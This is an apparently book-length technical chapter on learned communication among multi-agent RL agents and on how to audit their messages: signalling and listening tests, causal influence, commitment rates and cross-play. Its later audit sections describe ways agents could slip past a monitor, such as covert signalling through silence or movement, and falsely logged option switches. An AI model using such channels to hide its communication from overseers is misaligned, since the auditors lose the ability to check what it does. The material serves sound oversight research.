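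In all six settings, intention sharing outperformed every other method on average over ten training runs. The advantage was clearest when four predators had to catch prey in pairs. There, intention sharing did better than no communication, but three other methods of learning messages did not. In two hunting tasks, Kim and colleagues also trained agents that imagined their own future but didn't share it. These agents did worse than agents that sent their plans, so the benefit doesn't come only from thinking ahead.

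The weights show that the messages are only partly about the future. In a hunting task with three predators that could see everything, the present had an average weight of 0.33 and the most distant step 0.20. When the predators could see each other only at short range, the weight of the most distant step fell to 0.14 and the weight of the next step rose from 0.18 to 0.22. The weighting also affected the reward. With four predators, agents that used a plain average of the five steps earned about the same reward as agents that did not communicate.

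The message is harder to read than the imagined trajectory, because it compresses the trajectory's predicted positions and actions into a vector of three or five numbers. An auditor would want each agent to log the trajectory, which is easy to read, with the message.

Even a readable plan may be out of date by the time it arrives. In one episode shown by Kim and colleagues, an agent planned to go left but headed for the centre after receiving the others' messages. *Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* calls this mismatch between announced intentions and final decisions "message deceiving", although no agent needs to intend it. It can happen whenever agents revise their plans at the same moment, as when the two taxis both switch to passenger Q. The paper's remedy is to have leaders share their intentions with followers, but not the reverse.

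Self-driving cars are an obvious use for shared plans. In *IntNet* (2026), simulated cars first exchange their current observations and then their predicted ones. Each round has its own scheduler because bandwidth is limited.

### Eight symbols against one bit

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, compare plan messages directly with a code that agents invent. Two agents have to occupy two goals on a grid, one each, and can see only two cells away. In the first system, each agent sends one bit per step, and its meaning comes entirely from the reward. In the second, each agent runs its own policy three steps ahead in imagination and compresses the result into eight symbols, each from an alphabet of eight. These are the success rates:

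| Grid | No messages | One learned bit | Plan message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The gap between the plan message and the learned message is huge, but its cause is unclear. A plan message carries 24 bits, compared with one for the learned message. Hill and colleagues tried larger learned codes, but these did worse, and only a single symbol with two or three possible values got above 1 per cent success. This suggests that bandwidth alone doesn't explain the gap. However, the plan system also has a larger network, which might help even if the message is not really a plan.

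There is some reason to doubt that the imagined states in Hill and colleagues' system predict the future. Kim and colleagues train their predictors on what actually happened next. Hill and colleagues, as they describe their system, train everything on the task reward, so nothing forces the imagined states to resemble the real ones that follow. They could have checked the resemblance by comparing the two sets of states. The eight symbols also have no assigned meanings, so an outsider would have to decipher a learned code with nearly 17 million possible messages.

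The silent agents' score of 0.0 is also suspicious, because two agents moving at random would stand on both goals at once in 3 or 4 per cent of episodes on the smaller grid. The score suggests that training went wrong rather than that the task is impossible without messages. Hill and colleagues don't report how many training runs each figure is based on or how much the runs varied.

### Passing the receiver's errors back

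The failure of wider learned codes in that experiment shows a general difficulty with trial and error. A message brings no reward until the receiver knows how to use it, and the receiver can't learn to use it until it means something. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example. One agent sees a random bit and can send one bit to a second agent, which sees another random bit and must choose an action. The right action depends on both random bits and scores 1, while a wrong action scores −1. While the receiver ignores the message, the average score is 0 whatever the sender sends, so the sender has no reason to prefer one message over another.

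Their method, Differentiable Inter-Agent Learning (DIAL), avoids this problem by connecting the agents' networks during training. The sender outputs a real number, which goes straight into the receiver's network. When the receiver misjudges the value of an action, backpropagation corrects the sender, as it does in CommNet. The size and direction of this correction depend on what the receiver saw and did, so the corrections don't cancel out as the rewards do.

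After training, the channel carries only bits. DIAL prepares for this by adding noise to the message $m$ in training and squashing the result to between 0 and 1:

$$\hat{m} = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}(m + \text{noise}) & \text{in training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0,\ \text{otherwise } 0 & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the value that Foerster and colleagues mostly use. If the sender outputs 0.5, the receiver will often get anything from 0.18 to 0.92, and can infer almost nothing from it. If the sender outputs 6, the receiver will usually get between 0.98 and 1. The sender therefore learns to use large positive or negative numbers, which can be converted to bits with little loss. *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (2016) also describes the noise as forcing agents to send almost discrete messages.

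In one test by Foerster and colleagues, two agents each see a picture of a handwritten digit and must guess the other's digit after five steps. Each agent sends one bit per step, but the last bit arrives too late to use. The other four bits allow 16 combinations, enough to encode the ten digits. Agents trained with DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, while agents trained by trial and error failed to learn the task.

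Foerster and colleagues worked out what the bits meant by recording 1,000 episodes after training. They did the same for a riddle in which prisoners visit a room one at a time and can communicate only through a light switch. With three prisoners, the agents learned to use the switch to show whether one or two of them had already been there. So an outsider can sometimes read a learned code, but these codes had very few symbols and the agents had very little to communicate in each task.

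DIAL does best when the agents share one network and so use the same code for their messages. In the riddle with four prisoners, agents with separate networks that learned by trial and error did no better than agents that couldn't communicate.

### Messages that must describe the scene

DIAL needs a central training system that can pass errors from one agent to another. Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, do without one. Each agent trains separately and learns two things:

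- As a sender, it compresses its view into a short string of symbols from which its own decoder can rebuild the view as closely as possible.
- As a receiver, it learns by reinforcement how to act on the strings it gets.

The decoder rebuilds $\phi$, a list of features that the agent's image network extracts from the view. The sender's loss is $\|\phi - \hat{\phi}\|^2$, the squared difference between the original features and the rebuilt ones. The reward doesn't directly affect what the symbols mean. Their meaning stays tied to what the agent sees, so the receiver can learn from consistent messages.

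Lin and colleagues tested this in three cooperative tasks. In the first, two agents each see a picture from one of ten classes and have to name the class of the other's picture. In the second, they must open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents look for a goal in a 15×15 grid. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| How the sender learns | Naming pictures: reward | Two doors: reward | Finding the goal: steps |
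|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| From the reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| From the reward, with extra pressure to send and use information | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| By rebuilding its view | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Reconstructing the observation outperformed the other methods in every comparison by more than the margin of error. The comparisons did not include methods like DIAL, which pass gradients between agents, because Lin and colleagues wanted a method that works when agents train separately.

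Lin and colleagues then let the reward adjust the messages as well, by adding another network on top of the compressed view. This lowered the reward in two of the tasks and made little difference in the third, even though the new network could have learned to pass on the original message unchanged. They suspect that the noisy reward signal interfered with the rest of the training.

A sender that tries to reconstruct everything it observes can waste symbols on details no other agent needs. The map in the third task has 25 obstacles and one goal, so a message that describes the obstacles well may still omit the goal. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their agents communicate indiscriminately and would struggle in tasks where they need to be selective.

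These messages are tied to the scene, but people can't necessarily read them. In the door task, a message is one of 1,024 possible strings. Lin and colleagues grouped about 4,000 messages by similarity and found that some groups matched recognisable situations, such as the red door being open. But different agents may use different strings for the same thing, so an auditor might need a separate dictionary for each agent.

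### Vectors between language models

Language-model agents normally communicate in text. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, a 2026 paper, notes that the models' decoders output only text. But each model computes its text from internal vectors, which a developer with access to them could pass directly to another model.

Language models could send more information in a vector than in a word piece. For example, a word piece from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,000 16-bit numbers can hold 64,000 bits, as much as about 3,900 word pieces. A model may not be able to use all of that capacity. The receiving model would also have to learn to use the vectors, because nothing makes two separately trained models represent the same idea with the same numbers. The experiments above trained small networks from scratch,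 so they are a poor guide to how much language models would gain.

If agents stopped using text, an auditor who can now read every message between them would have only lists of numbers. Any translation into words could miss something the receiver uses, as with the vectors aligned to phrases. Text has limits too. The same 2026 paper raises the question of whether agents that talk to each other really come to understand the world in the same way or only appear to.

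### Does imposed meaning waste capacity?

Some researchers prefer to let agents develop their own code. Agents could in principle discover any meaning that a designer might impose, so the best code they could develop is at least as good as a designed one and may be better. Li, Zhou and Allen (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication For Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, write that continuous messages sacrifice interpretability for high capacity, so they let agents learn discrete messages instead.

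A second game from Foerster and colleagues shows how imposing a meaning on messages can lower the reward. Each agent sees a coloured digit and can send one bit. A receiver that knows whether the other's digit is odd or even can earn 2 on average, while one that knows its colour can earn only 1. "Red" and "green" are easy messages to read, but requiring agents to use them would halve the best possible average reward.

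The argument for imposing what messages say is that training may never find the best code. Ahilan and Dayan's results fit this. The free code was as good as the named goals with three landmarks and slightly better with six, but with twelve the agents didn't find a good code in the time they had. Lin and colleagues' extra network could have improved the imposed messages but made them worse. Toquebiau and colleagues, like Wittner, also credit language with helping agents work with partners they didn't train with.

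Much of this evidence compares messages with imposed meanings to codes learned from the reward alone, which is the weakest way to learn a code. Kim and colleagues' method also beat DIAL, but its messages are themselves free vectors, so the result supports giving the sender better information to compress and is little evidence for making messages readable. Toquebiau and colleagues test imposed meaning more directly, because their simplest baseline sends vectors and trains them by passing errors between agents. However, the language also gives their agents a hint about what matters, which weakens the comparison.

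The case for readable messages is therefore strongest when the task is large and the designer knows what the agents need to tell each other. Readable messages can then reduce reward only slightly or even increase it, though Ahilan and Dayan's table is the only direct measurement here of how naming goals affects reward.

To measure how much fixed meanings reduce the reward on a particular task, a builder can train the team twice, with the same number of bits and the same method, once with fixed meanings and once without. Agents can also send a readable name together with a few free bits, whose meanings they learn in training. If the free bits raise the reward, the vocabulary probably leaves out useful information. For Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's taxis, two free bits would be enough to supply the destination that "Put" omits.

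## Testing what messages mean and whether they are used

After training, an auditor can test whether a team's messages carry information and whether other agents act on them. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) treat these as separate properties in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. It shows *positive listening* if another agent's messages change its behaviour. Communication needs both, because a receiver can ignore even a very informative message (*Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, 2020).

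Both definitions are loose, since even a slight dependence counts as signalling and a single effective message counts as listening. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand" and adds a version that includes sensitivity. A survey, *Emergent Language* (2024), uses a looser definition that counts an agent as listening even if it processes a message and then rejects it. An observer who sees only behaviour couldn't tell that agent from one that never read the message. Measuring how much a message changes behaviour is therefore more useful than asking whether the agent listens at all.

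For a team whose weights no longer change, an audit can go in this order:

1. Log every gate decision, message, option and action.
2. Test whether the agents send messages when they should.
3. Decode what the messages reveal about the sender.
4. Replace messages and see whether the receivers behave differently.
5. Compare what agents announce with what they do next.

Many evaluations decode messages but don't test whether agents use them. Lowe and colleagues found that most measures in use at the time tested signalling rather than listening, and ran an experiment to show why this matters.

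### Informative messages that nobody used

In their experiment, two agents play a game in which each chooses one of two, four or eight actions. A table gives each agent's reward for every combination of actions, and both agents can see both tables. Before acting, they take turns sending one symbol, without penalty. The rewards change at random every round, so an agent can't learn one good action and repeat it.

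After training, an agent's symbol revealed part of its next action. Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents in the same way but replaced every message with a random symbol before it reached the receiver. The sender's choice of symbol could no longer affect anyone. The table gives the information that the original symbol carried about the sender's next action, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

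| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Receivers get random symbols | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The symbols were about as informative when no agent could receive them as when one could. Replacing the messages with random ones also hardly changed the agents' rewards, which in the smallest game were 1.43 with normal messages and 1.42 with random ones.

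The last two rows of the table explain the result. In the standard design, the same hidden layers feed both the action and the message. As the agent learns to choose good actions, these layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions. The message therefore carries information about the agent's situation even if the message output is untrained. When the action and the message have separate networks, most of that information disappears from the message.

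The receivers also had little to gain from using the messages. Lowe and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the other agent's action, and it did about as well with the reward tables alone as with both the tables and the message.

Lowe and colleagues expect that this failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, though they don't claim it is common. IC3Net is an obvious candidate because its agents send the same hidden state they use to choose their actions. Some signalling is therefore built into the design, so detecting it gives little evidence of whether the agents have learned to communicate.

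### What to log and how to test the timing

The log should have an entry for every agent at every step, including steps when the agent sends nothing. Each entry should contain the agent's observation, its gate's probability and decision, the message, the current option, whether that option has just ended, and the action. To replay a situation, the auditor also needs the contents of each agent's memory and the random seed. A recording of the channel is better evidence of what an agent sent than the agent's own account.

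If the sending rule is fixed, as in Kaman's gate, the auditor can recompute each decision, and any mismatch means the software or the log is wrong. Han and colleagues' agents send only when they switch options, so the auditor can check that every message coincides with a switch and vice versa.

A learned gate has no correct answer to recompute, but the auditor can still compare its message rate with its budget. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, trained cars at a road junction with a reward penalty for departing from a set budget. With a budget of 50 per cent, the cars sent messages 58.8 per cent of the time on the easy map and 44.5 per cent on the medium map. The penalty kept the cars near the budget but didn't guarantee that they stayed within it.

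The auditor can also look for a pattern in when agents send messages, write it down as a rule, and count the exceptions in new episodes. For example, Karten and colleagues found that cars tended to announce themselves when they entered the junction and then sent messages only at key points on their route. The auditor can also check for empty messages. The cars often sent a token that carried no information, and at least 30 per cent of all messages could have been blocked without harm.

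### How much a message reveals

To decode simple messages, an auditor can count how often each one comes before each action. Suppose a log contains 100 messages:

| Message | Sender then moved north | Sender then moved south | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "north" | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| "south" | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

*Mutual information* measures how much the message reduces uncertainty about the move:

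$$I(M;A) = \sum_{m,a} p(m,a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}$$

Here $p(m,a)$ is the share of cases with message $m$ and action $a$. Going through the table row by row gives

$$0.320 - 0.108 - 0.146 + 0.332 \approx 0.40 \text{ bits}$$

Without the message, the uncertainty about the move is 0.99 bits, which is the most any message could remove. This message removes about two fifths of that, or 0.28 nats, the unit Lowe and colleagues use in their table. That is somewhat more than the symbols carry in their smallest game.

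Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information. With two symbols and two actions, 100 meaningless messages would give an estimate of less than 0.01 bits on average. With ten symbols and five actions, the average would be roughly a quarter of a bit. The auditor can check for this by repeatedly shuffling the messages among the steps and recalculating the estimate each time. If the real estimate isn't clearly above the shuffled ones, the log contains no good evidence of signalling.

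Counting doesn't work for long messages or lists of numbers, because the same message may never occur twice. An auditor can instead train a *probe*, a small network that predicts the sender's observation or action from the message. If the probe succeeds on new episodes, the message contains that information. But the receiver may already have known it, so the auditor can then compare a probe trained on what the receiver sees with one trained on that view plus the message. The difference in accuracy measures how much information the message adds, and in Lowe and colleagues' games it was close to zero.

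Li and colleagues used probes to predict an agent's action from the message it sent, as a measure of signalling, and from the messages it received, as a measure of listening. The listening test is weak evidence that agents use the messages they receive, because if both agents respond to the same thing in the environment, the sender's message will predict the receiver's action even if the receiver never reads it.

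### What people can read

A probe can find information in messages that no person could extract. In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) tried to address this with a program that searches messages for rules people can read. In their task, a speaker describes a picture with a string of symbols and a listener picks it out from several others. The program groups the messages by a labelled property of the picture, such as its shape, and looks for symbols that stay the same within a group but differ between groups.

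The program worked best where the agents were least accurate. With simple geometric shapes, listeners chose correctly only 24 to 36 per cent of the time, but the program found some clear rules. In one version, a particular pattern meant that both shapes were filled in, and nothing in the messages gave their relative position. With photographs, listeners were right 94 to 95 per cent of the time, but the messages were almost unrelated to the labelled properties. The program still matched whole strings to single labels, such as "skateboarding", but found no reusable parts. The agents may have identified the photographs by visual details that nobody had labelled, which the program would miss because it searches for labelled properties.

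Karten and colleagues tested learned codes on people. In their first experiment, 76 participants played with an agent in a game where a parent looks for a lost child on a grid. The child sends one of nine tokens to describe its location. With the learned "prototype" tokens, similar tokens referred to nearby places. The comparison code used tokens that were all equally different from each other, so participants had to memorise each one. These are the main results, with a limit of 20 steps:

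| | Prototype tokens | Comparison tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps, both roles | 12.74 | 13.64 |
| Average steps when the person sends | 13.09 | 14.54 |
| When the person reads | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Karten and colleagues conclude that people can interpret the prototype tokens. Their evidence is much stronger for people sending tokens than for people reading them, and an auditor has to read them. They suggest that people in the parent's role kept searching after an unhelpful message, which could have hidden a difference between the codes. The screen also showed the tokens on a map, with similar ones close together, which an auditor with only a list of token numbers wouldn't have.

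In their second experiment, 126 participants each drove one car through a junction with several trained agents. Participants reached the other side in 74.6 per cent of trials when the agents sent messages at every step, 80.1 per cent when they sent about half as many, and 79.1 per cent when they sent about 30 per cent as many. Participants also reacted fastest at the middle rate. A program translated the agents' tokens into warning triangles on the screen, so the experiment is evidence that fewer messages can help people when the messages have already been decoded for them.

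People may also find an explanation clear without being able to use it. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models learning the negotiation game Diplomacy. These models write ordinary text, so the difficulty is describing how their behaviour changes during training. Yan and colleagues generated descriptions from a language model's summaries of the games, from individual features found by a *sparse autoencoder* (a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler features), and from groups of those features.

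Three experts rated the summaries highly for clarity and helpfulness. Yan and colleagues then asked language models to judge which of two short passages came from later in training, with and without each description. Only 3 of the 14 summaries clearly improved the judgements, compared with 9 of 20 single features and 26 of 29 groups. The test favoured descriptions of features that were easy to spot in a short passage, because one passage in each pair came from examples in which the feature appeared. Still, Yan and colleagues conclude from their studies with people that even interesting features "may be worse than useless to humans". An audit should therefore ask readers to predict what the sender saw or will do from messages they haven't seen before, rather than ask whether an explanation makes sense.

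### Replacing a message

Suppose the receiver in the 100-message example usually does the opposite of what the sender announces, moving south after 45 of the 50 "north" messages and north after 40 of the 50 "south" messages. The mutual information between the message and the receiver's move is again 0.40 bits, which looks like good evidence of listening.

Two different receivers could produce this log. The first reads the message and covers the other half of the grid. The second ignores the message, but both agents can see which half has more prey. The sender goes there, and the receiver has learned to take the other half. An auditor who only watched couldn't tell these receivers apart, even with 100,000 messages.

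To distinguish them, the auditor restores a situation in which the sender sent "north", replaces the message with "south" and leaves everything else unchanged:

| Receiver | Chance of moving south after "north" | Chance of moving south after the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the message | 90% | 20% |
| Ignores the message | 90% | 90% |

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned this comparison into a measure of *causal influence*, which they also used to reward senders during training. In slightly adapted form, the influence of message $m$ is

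$$I_{causal}(m) = D_{KL}\left(p(a \mid m,s,u)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{m'} q(m')\,p(a \mid m',s,u)\right)$$

The receiver sees $s$, has memory $u$ and takes action $a$. The sum is its average behaviour over the possible messages, weighted by $q$. Jaques and colleagues stress that the calculation must hold the memory fixed as well as the view, because earlier events could otherwise explain the difference.

If "north" and "south" have equal weight, the receiver that reads messages moves south 55 per cent of the time on average. The influence of "north" is then

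$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.55} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.45} = 0.42 \text{ bits}$$

The influence of "south" is 0.37 bits, so the average is 0.40. For the receiver that ignores messages, the influence is zero.

The measured influence depends on how the auditor weights the messages. If the auditor weights them by how often the sender would send them in that situation, and the sender would always send "north", the average includes only "north", so the measured influence is zero even for a receiver that reads every message. The auditor can avoid this by giving equal weight to each message in a plausible set.

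Lowe and colleagues ran a similar test on their agents. Mutual information should be zero when the message has no effect, but their minimum score is 1.386 with four symbols and 2.303 with ten. These are the natural logarithms of 4 and 10, so the published scores seem to include a constant. With that constant subtracted, the average influence was only about 0.02 nats in the smallest game and 0.00 in the largest. In the smallest game, the score was within 2 per cent of the minimum in 89 per cent of rounds, so messages may have had some effect in the remaining 11 per cent.

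An average can also hide short periods of influence. In Jaques and colleagues' experiments, an agent's influence was above its mean at fewer than 10 per cent of steps. An auditor who replaced 20 messages at random might test only one or two that mattered. Auditors would do better to include situations where a wrong move does the most damage and report those results separately.

A replacement message should be one the receiver could plausibly have received. Lowe and colleagues warn against setting messages to zero in a trained team, because a neural network may fail on unfamiliar input even if the original messages carried no information. Their formal definition of listening has the same weakness, since it compares a message with a vector of zeros. A message from elsewhere in the log is usually better. If the team has a gate, silence is also a fair replacement, because the receivers were trained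 with it. Even a real message can be strange in context, for example if it reports prey in a corner that the receiver can see is empty.

After the replacement, the auditor should let the episode continue, because a message may affect a later move rather than the next one. Comparing the final rewards also helps show whether listening was useful. Jaques and colleagues found that agents that were influenced more tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in another. These correlations were calculated across 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds, so better training might have increased both influence and reward.

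Researchers have begun similar work on language models that exchange internal vectors. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) found that, for roughly the first 2,000 training steps, the receiver did not effectively distinguish vectors that matched its task from mismatched ones. *HyLaT* (2026) found that agents attend heavily to each other's vectors in the second round of an exchange, and that the vectors cluster by subject area. But the paper acknowledges that attention is not a causal explanation, and the clusters show only what a message is about, not what it contributes to the answer.

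### Whether agents keep to their announcements

A receiver may act on every message and still do badly if the sender doesn't follow its own announcements. Han and colleagues' measure, how often agents change options, is imperfect by their own account because it can't separate out the effect on other agents. For an audit, a more direct measure is a *commitment rate*:

$$K = \frac{\text{announcements that the sender then carried out}}{\text{all announcements}}$$

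In the 100-message example, the sender did what it announced $45 + 40 = 85$ times, a rate of 85 per cent. The fair comparison is with 50 per cent, the rate expected if the sender had chosen its messages at random but moved north equally often.

Commitment and mutual information measure different things. If an agent always announces "north" and always goes north, its commitment rate is 100 per cent, but its messages carry no information. An agent that always does the opposite of what it announces has a commitment rate of zero, although its messages reveal its moves perfectly. Teammates trained with that agent would cope well, but a person who took its messages literally would be wrong every time.

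For longer options, the auditor has to decide what counts as carrying out an announcement. Suppose taxis announce 100 trips, complete 70, replace 22 with a new announcement, and abandon 8 without telling anyone. The commitment rate is 70 per cent, but the 8 abandoned trips deserve the most attention because the other taxis kept relying on outdated plans. The auditor should also check where each taxi went, since a taxi could keep "GetB" in its log while driving somewhere else.

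Some messages don't say what an agent will do next. In Karten and colleagues' work, cars sent the same token whether they were about to move or brake. An auditor could test whether the token matched the car's location, but not whether the car kept to a plan.

### Does a message away from an option boundary stand out?

Options might make messages easier to audit. If agents may send messages only when they finish one option and choose another, a message at any other step is suspicious, even if the auditor doesn't know what it means. An agent with ten-step options reaches about eight such boundaries in an 80-step episode, so the other 72 or so steps should be silent. With a gate that can open at any step, an auditor couldn't identify a stray message by its timing.

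This argument is an inference from how these systems work. Han and colleagues built teams that communicate at option boundaries, as did Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan, but neither group tested whether this helps an auditor. To test this directly, researchers could plant extra messages in the logs of teams with and without options, then compare how many of those messages auditors find.

The argument also depends on a strict rule that agents send messages only at option boundaries. Chakravorty and colleagues' agents may broadcast in the middle of an option, so a message there is not a fault. If agents switch options at more than half of all steps, as Han and colleagues' free-switching taxis did, there are so many boundaries that few messages would look out of place.

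Learned options cause a more serious problem because their boundaries may be visible only in the agent's own records. With "GetB", an auditor can see whether the taxi has reached Blue. But an agent walking down a corridor may report that option 3 has ended and option 5 has begun without any change in its movement. A faulty agent could record a switch whenever it sent a message, and every message would pass the check. The auditor could use part of the log to learn where option 3 usually ends, then test the remaining episodes against that pattern. This wouldn't work for an option with no regular end point.

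Timing checks also miss the information carried by silence, which can change other agents' beliefs as much as a message does. An agent that may speak or stay silent at each of eight boundaries has 256 possible patterns, so its pattern could convey up to eight bits without the agent ever sending a message at the wrong time.

Agents can communicate without a message channel. In one of Jaques and colleagues' games, agents collect apples that they can see only at short range. One agent learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so other agents could infer from its movement that there was an apple outside their view. A message log would not show this signal, but an auditor can find it by replacing movements instead of messages and measuring how the other agents respond, as Jaques and colleagues did to calculate influence in this game.

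A boundary check can find some faults with little effort, especially when the options have names and visible end points. It can't replace tests of what messages mean and whether agents use them.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose an auditor runs 300 episodes and finds no forbidden messages. If such a message occurred in a share $p$ of episodes, the chance of 300 clean ones would be $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1 per cent, this is 0.049. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 1 per cent. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean episodes:

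| Episodes with no fault | Upper limit on the fault rate, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One fault in 300 episodes would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. The auditor would then need about 473 episodes in total, without a second fault, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

These limits apply to episodes, not individual decisions. Ten agents make 240,000 gate decisions in 300 episodes of 80 steps, but dividing 3 by that number would be wrong because decisions within an episode share the same map, starting positions and earlier messages, so they are not independent tests. The calculation also assumes that the check catches every fault. If it catches only half, 300 clean episodes support a limit of about 2 per cent. Planting known faults in the log is a good way to estimate how many the check misses.

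A limit of 1 per cent may still be too high for the intended use. A team that runs 1,000 episodes a day could have ten faults a day at that rate.

The limit also holds only for the team and conditions that the auditor tested. Karten and colleagues' cars learned somewhat different codes under different message budgets. The slope relating distances between tokens to distances on the road was 1.94 with constant messages, 1.09 at half that rate and 2.36 at 30 per cent, so a decoding made for one version could be wrong for another. The auditor would need to run new tests for new weights, a new message penalty or an unfamiliar partner.

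The same agents may fail when the traffic changes. Suppose a fault occurs whenever three taxis reach a station together, which happens in 0.1 per cent of test episodes but 20 per cent of rush-hour episodes. An auditor who runs 300 test episodes has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no faults and reporting a fault rate below 1 per cent. Testing 14 rush-hour episodes would have a 96 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

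## Auditing agents that were not trained together

The audit described so far needs fixed weights and access to every agent's memory. In an *open deployment*, the auditor has neither. For example, taxis from several companies come and go at the same station, and each company wants its own taxis to earn the fares. The weights keep changing because each company continues to train its software. Each company also holds only its own logs, so an auditor may see what a taxi sent but not what it had observed.

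The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of software versions. Suppose five companies each have four versions on the road. Those 20 versions form 210 pairs, counting pairs of the same version. Showing that a pair's fault rate is below about 1 per cent takes 300 episodes without a fault, so the auditor needs 63,000 episodes to cover every pair. Replacing one version creates 20 new pairs to test, which takes another 6,000 episodes. The results also go out of date quickly. If nine taxis share a station and each has a one-in-thirty chance of an update on any day, the chance that all nine still run the audited software after a week is 12 per cent.

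Two lines of research deal with unfamiliar partners. In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent learns its partners' skills and habits while working with them. In *zero-shot coordination*, agents have to cooperate the first time they meet, with no time to learn about each other, though their developers may agree on a general training method in advance. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) lists working with partners that are still learning as an open problem in ad hoc teamwork. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) notes that earlier work on ad hoc teamwork often gave agents either no direct channel or a very restrictive protocol that they already knew. Much of that work therefore does not address whether unfamiliar agents understand each other's messages.

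### Why a private code fails with strangers

Suppose two companies each train taxis that use six symbols for their six high-level choices, and training assigns the meanings arbitrarily. On average, only one symbol will mean the same thing to both companies' taxis, so a taxi would misread about five in six messages from the other company. The chance that all six meanings agree is 1 in 720.

Misreading a message can be worse than never receiving it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog that a wall hides from Bob. She can signal to him by switching a light on or off without penalty, or remove the wall for a penalty of 5 so that he sees the animal. The pair gains 10 if Bob guesses the animal correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. Either player can also back out for a small reward.

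If Bob reads the light correctly with probability $p$ and always guesses, signalling earns the pair

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

Removing the wall earns $10 - 5 = 5$, so signalling is better only if $p$ is above 0.75. Partners who trained together can have $p = 1$ and earn 10 from signalling. Strangers with no shared code have $p = 0.5$ and earn nothing on average from signalling, so they should remove the wall.

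### Self-play, cross-play and Other-Play

The usual way to detect a private code is to compare agents' scores in *self-play*, where they work with the partners they trained with, and *cross-play*, where they work with agents from a separate training run. A large gap between the scores means the agents rely on habits their new partners don't share.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and one pays 0.9. Agents that train together learn to pull the same one of the nine and earn 1. Strangers who each pick one of the nine match one time in nine, so they earn 0.11 on average. They could earn 0.9 by both pulling the lever that pays 0.9.

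Other-Play trains agents to find such solutions. It starts from the *symmetries* of a task, which are relabellings that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, while swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever isn't. The training objective is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; E_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two agents' policies, and $\phi$ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set of symmetries $\Phi$. In practice, each agent gets its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. A private agreement to pull "the third lever" then stops working, because the third lever for one agent is usually a different lever for the other.

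Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partner about colour or number. The five colours are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player. The base method was SAD, a leading method for Hanabi at the time. Some versions also learned to predict whether a card was playable or safe to discard. Each row of the table comes from 12 trained models with four network designs:

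| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

An auditor who looked only at self-play would rate the four methods nearly equal. In cross-play, where agents are paired with partners they did not train with, the plain SAD agents failed almost completely. One of them hinted a colour to mean "discard the first card", but its partner read the hint as "play the second card". Card prediction alone raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play alone, which suggests that tying behaviour to facts about the cards matters as much as removing arbitrary labels.

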